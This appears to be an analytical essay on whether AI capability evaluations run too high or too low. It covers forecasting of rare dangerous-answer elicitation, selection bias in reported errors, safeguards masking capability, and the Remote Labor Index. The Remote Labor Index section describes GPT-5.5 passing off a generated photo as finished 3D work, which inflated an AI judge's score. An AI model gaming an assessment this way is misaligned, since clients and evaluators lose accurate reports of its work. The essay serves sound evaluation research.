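The difference matters when someone is trying to cause harm. Suppose each request in a set of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. In a second set of 1,000, one request produces them 1% of the time and the rest never do. Sending every request once gives about a 1% chance of a dangerous answer in either set. But an attacker who finds the one request that works in the second set and sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of success.

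Jones and colleagues therefore measure each test request's own probability, which they call its elicitation probability, and use the most dangerous requests to forecast what a much larger number would produce. They convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Near the top of the score range, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test requests, for example, they can estimate how dangerous the worst request in 100,000 will be, even if no test request produced a harmful answer.

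They tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but an ordinary test that turns up no harmful answers gives no estimate of the risk. Their forecasts for the worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole range of scores. So the choice of statistical method can bias estimates in one direction.

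The method deals only with scale. It assumes users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did, so it can't account for a new jailbreak or a better scaffold.

A large number of users will find rare failures too. A model that answers an easy question correctly 99.9% of the time will get it wrong about a thousand times in a million, and users will take screenshots of some of those answers. The screenshots make the model look overrated, but they provide little evidence of the best it can do or how it typically performs. Collections of striking examples, whether impressive or silly, are a poor way to find out whether tests more often underestimate or overestimate models.

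### Which errors become public

Estimates that turn out to be right attract little attention. The estimate of Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits roughly matched later evidence, and it is in the table only because so many people had disputed Anthropic's claims about the model.

Uneven reporting can make a balanced set of errors look biased. Suppose 20 of 100 estimates are too low, 20 are too high and 60 are about right. If people publish half of the low ones, a fifth of the high ones and one in twenty of the accurate ones, the public record will contain ten low estimates, four high ones and three accurate ones. A reader would conclude that most estimates are too low, when only a fifth of the original 100 are.

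Decisions about release have a similar effect. A developer might withhold any model that scores 50% or more on its hacking tests, and then test two models that can each solve exactly half of the tasks. By chance, one scores 45% and the other 55%. The developer releases the first, and users may soon show that its score was too low. Hardly anyone outside the company can discover that the second model's score was too high, because the developer withheld that model. Withholding is rarely complete. Around 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, for example, but they don't publish everything they learn.

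Developers also release one model in several forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products have the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Because of Fable's safeguards, its use by millions of people provides very little evidence about how well the underlying model can hack.

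If the safeguards work, they prevent the misuse that would have shown that a capability estimate was too low. They can also make a model look weak in outsiders' tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives an example from Fable 5, an earlier version. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the testing company Vals AI passed the questions it refused to another model, Opus 4.8. It scored 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability, because the first includes Opus 4.8's answers and the second treats refusing a question as not knowing the answer.

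A security company gains commercially by showing that a model does much more inside its product than the developer reported, while a developer launching a model gains from high scores. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new Claude models led on 13 of the 15 score lines in Anthropic's launch comparison, and that Anthropic chose the customer testimonials. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had no score on several lines. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its Xhigh effort setting and Carbon scored 41.1% at Medium. The two companies' settings may not be equivalent, but such a comparison can overstate one model's capability and understate the other's.

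The table is missing overestimates of models that were never released and underestimates of capabilities that safeguards kept users from reaching. Nobody knows how many of each are missing, so there is no defensible way to correct the table for them.

### Slow trials and old models

Evidence about delivered performance is also distorted, because trials with people take so long that newer models usually exist by the time the results appear. METR tested Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 in its pilot with a fixed research task, but published the results on 30 November 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out. The only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review of medical research used GPT-4.

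*Frontier Lag* measures how widespread the problem is. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. They placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For 12,668 of the papers, they could calculate how far the tested model was below the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

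The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full papers stated when the testing took place, and the audit had to estimate many of the dates. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. The estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report their dates may be more careful to test recent models. In both groups of papers, the models tested still lag behind the best ones.

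Readers often can't see the lag. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the papers tested particular models. Among papers on models that can reason at length, only 21.2% of the full texts state whether the reasoning was switched on. A doctor who reads that "AI" can't diagnose an illness may therefore underestimate current models, even if the paper was right about the model it tested.

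*Frontier Lag* doesn't show that the papers' results were wrong, or that a better model would have succeeded. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, and they warn that a result's distance from the frontier doesn't measure how far it is from the truth, so their figure of 10.45 points can't go into the table as a signed error.

The lag affects how to read the table, because the evidence on delivered performance comes almost entirely from models released by 2025, while several of the ceiling results come from models released in 2026. Some of the difference between the two groups of results could therefore be due to newer models being compared with older ones. Evidence of how recent models perform in real work would help show how much.

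### What the Remote Labor Index can correct

The best-known measure of that kind, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), tests AI on 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the site Upwork. Each includes a client's brief, the files needed for the job and a professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

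In October 2025 the best agent automated six of 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%. By mid-2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from November, which put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% and both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. Hinchcliffe cautions that 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that AI can take over. The projects exclude physical work and any work that requires dealing directly with a client.

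Fable 5.2's result doesn't show that the 2.5% was too low, because the two figures describe different models. Suppose somebody in October 2025 had looked at coding scores and predicted that the best agent of the day would complete 20% of the projects. That prediction would have been 17.5 points too high, and Fable 5.2's success doesn't change that. Someone who predicted in 2025 that no AI would reach 40% for ten years would also have been wrong, but about the speed of progress.

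The 2.5% may still have been too low an estimate of the most the 2025 agents could do. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their budget as $30 per project. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours. It gave the agents a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% probably comes from these changes, but the Center's report does not test the 2025 agents in the new set-up, which would be needed to find out how much.

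The index also shows why evidence of this kind is scarce. Scale Labs relies on trained people to judge every project, which is so slow and expensive that it can't test new agents very often. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge instead. It adjusted the judge to match people's overall verdict on earlier models, then applied it to newer ones:

| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Error |
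|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | +11.7 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | +10.5 points |

The AI judge ranked the AI models well but gave the new ones two to three times the credit they deserved. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software. Because the AI and human judges assessed the same AI models by the same standard, this is a cleaner example of an overestimate than most rows in the table.

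### The case that estimates are too low

AISI makes the best-supported argument that capability estimates tend to be too low, based on its tests with larger token budgets. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* quotes AISI's warning that "we will keep being surprised" if evaluators keep treating capability as a fixed score rather than a curve that rises with computation. Falling prices could also let more people use these larger budgets.

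The table supports this for ceilings, since it has no clear case in which someone tried hard to find a model's limit and overestimated it. But the definition of a ceiling partly guarantees that, so the size of the errors is more informative than their direction. The argument is strongest for hacking; AISI's larger budgets barely changed the scores on software and medical questions.

More computation can also make results worse. Franzen reports that on FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored lower at its Max effort setting than at Xhigh, although Max cost an average of $44.70 per task. This doesn't reduce the best score the model can reach, since a user can choose the lower setting. But an evaluator who tries only the most expensive setting may miss that score.

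AISI's remedy is to test each model at several compute budgets and to treat a result as informative only when more compute no longer widens the range of tasks the model can do. This would catch errors caused by a small budget but not those caused by a weak scaffold, which is the more likely reason OpenAI and XBOW viewed GPT-5 differently.

### The case that estimates are too high

The opposing argument is that tests measure the kind of work AI does best. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts, so it has produced its largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, explains that the method is harder to apply where success is less well defined. Most benchmarks also need automatic checking, so their tasks resemble the training tasks, unlike much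 real work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable and on open-ended tasks, though they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They cite experiments in which leading agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. There they cited a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

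Epoch AI has tested the idea on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) had models do tasks such as graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that top Epoch AI's capabilities index, and none met the standard for an employee. The two results are compatible, because work can meet most of its requirements and still be unusable. Both come from one small employer. But they cover the newest models, which weakens the objection that only old models disappoint in real use.

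The table supports the direction of this argument, since the early estimate was too high in every row where people used the model for real or realistic work, or judged its output by the standards of such work. The table gives less support to the claim that the chasm is growing. METR's data on maintainers couldn't establish whether the gap was changing, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, more than most coding scores could have risen over the same period, because they were already high. A supporter of the argument can reply that a freelance project comes with a detailed brief, while a researcher has to decide what is worth doing. Whether the chasm is growing therefore depends on which work counts as open-ended.

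The rejected research papers alone also can't show whether the tests were too low or too high, because nobody had used a test score to predict that reviewers would accept the papers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to repeat the experiment with better models and scaffolds, so they don't treat the rejections as a permanent limit.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger overestimate. Naam compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with task lengths that forecasters have extrapolated from METR's time horizons. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. But these are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements. Differences in who was timed may also explain part of the gap, since METR's times come from people new to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times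 as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI and Google timed staff who knew the work well, correcting for that difference would reduce Naam's ratios to between about 2 and 8, which would still be overestimates.

Task length may not be the right scale for such work. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

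The two arguments overlap more than their conclusions suggest. The Decoder reports that AISI itself found that extra computation barely helps when feedback is missing or late. A model gets much less feedback when planning a research project than when writing code, and more tokens may only produce a longer version of the same bad plan.

They disagree about whether better methods could supply the missing feedback. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic agent improved the work and that, with the critic, extra spending produced better results. This suggests that tests of open-ended work can also underestimate what a model can do at its best. But the critic is an AI too, and the Center's AI judge rated the newest models far too highly.
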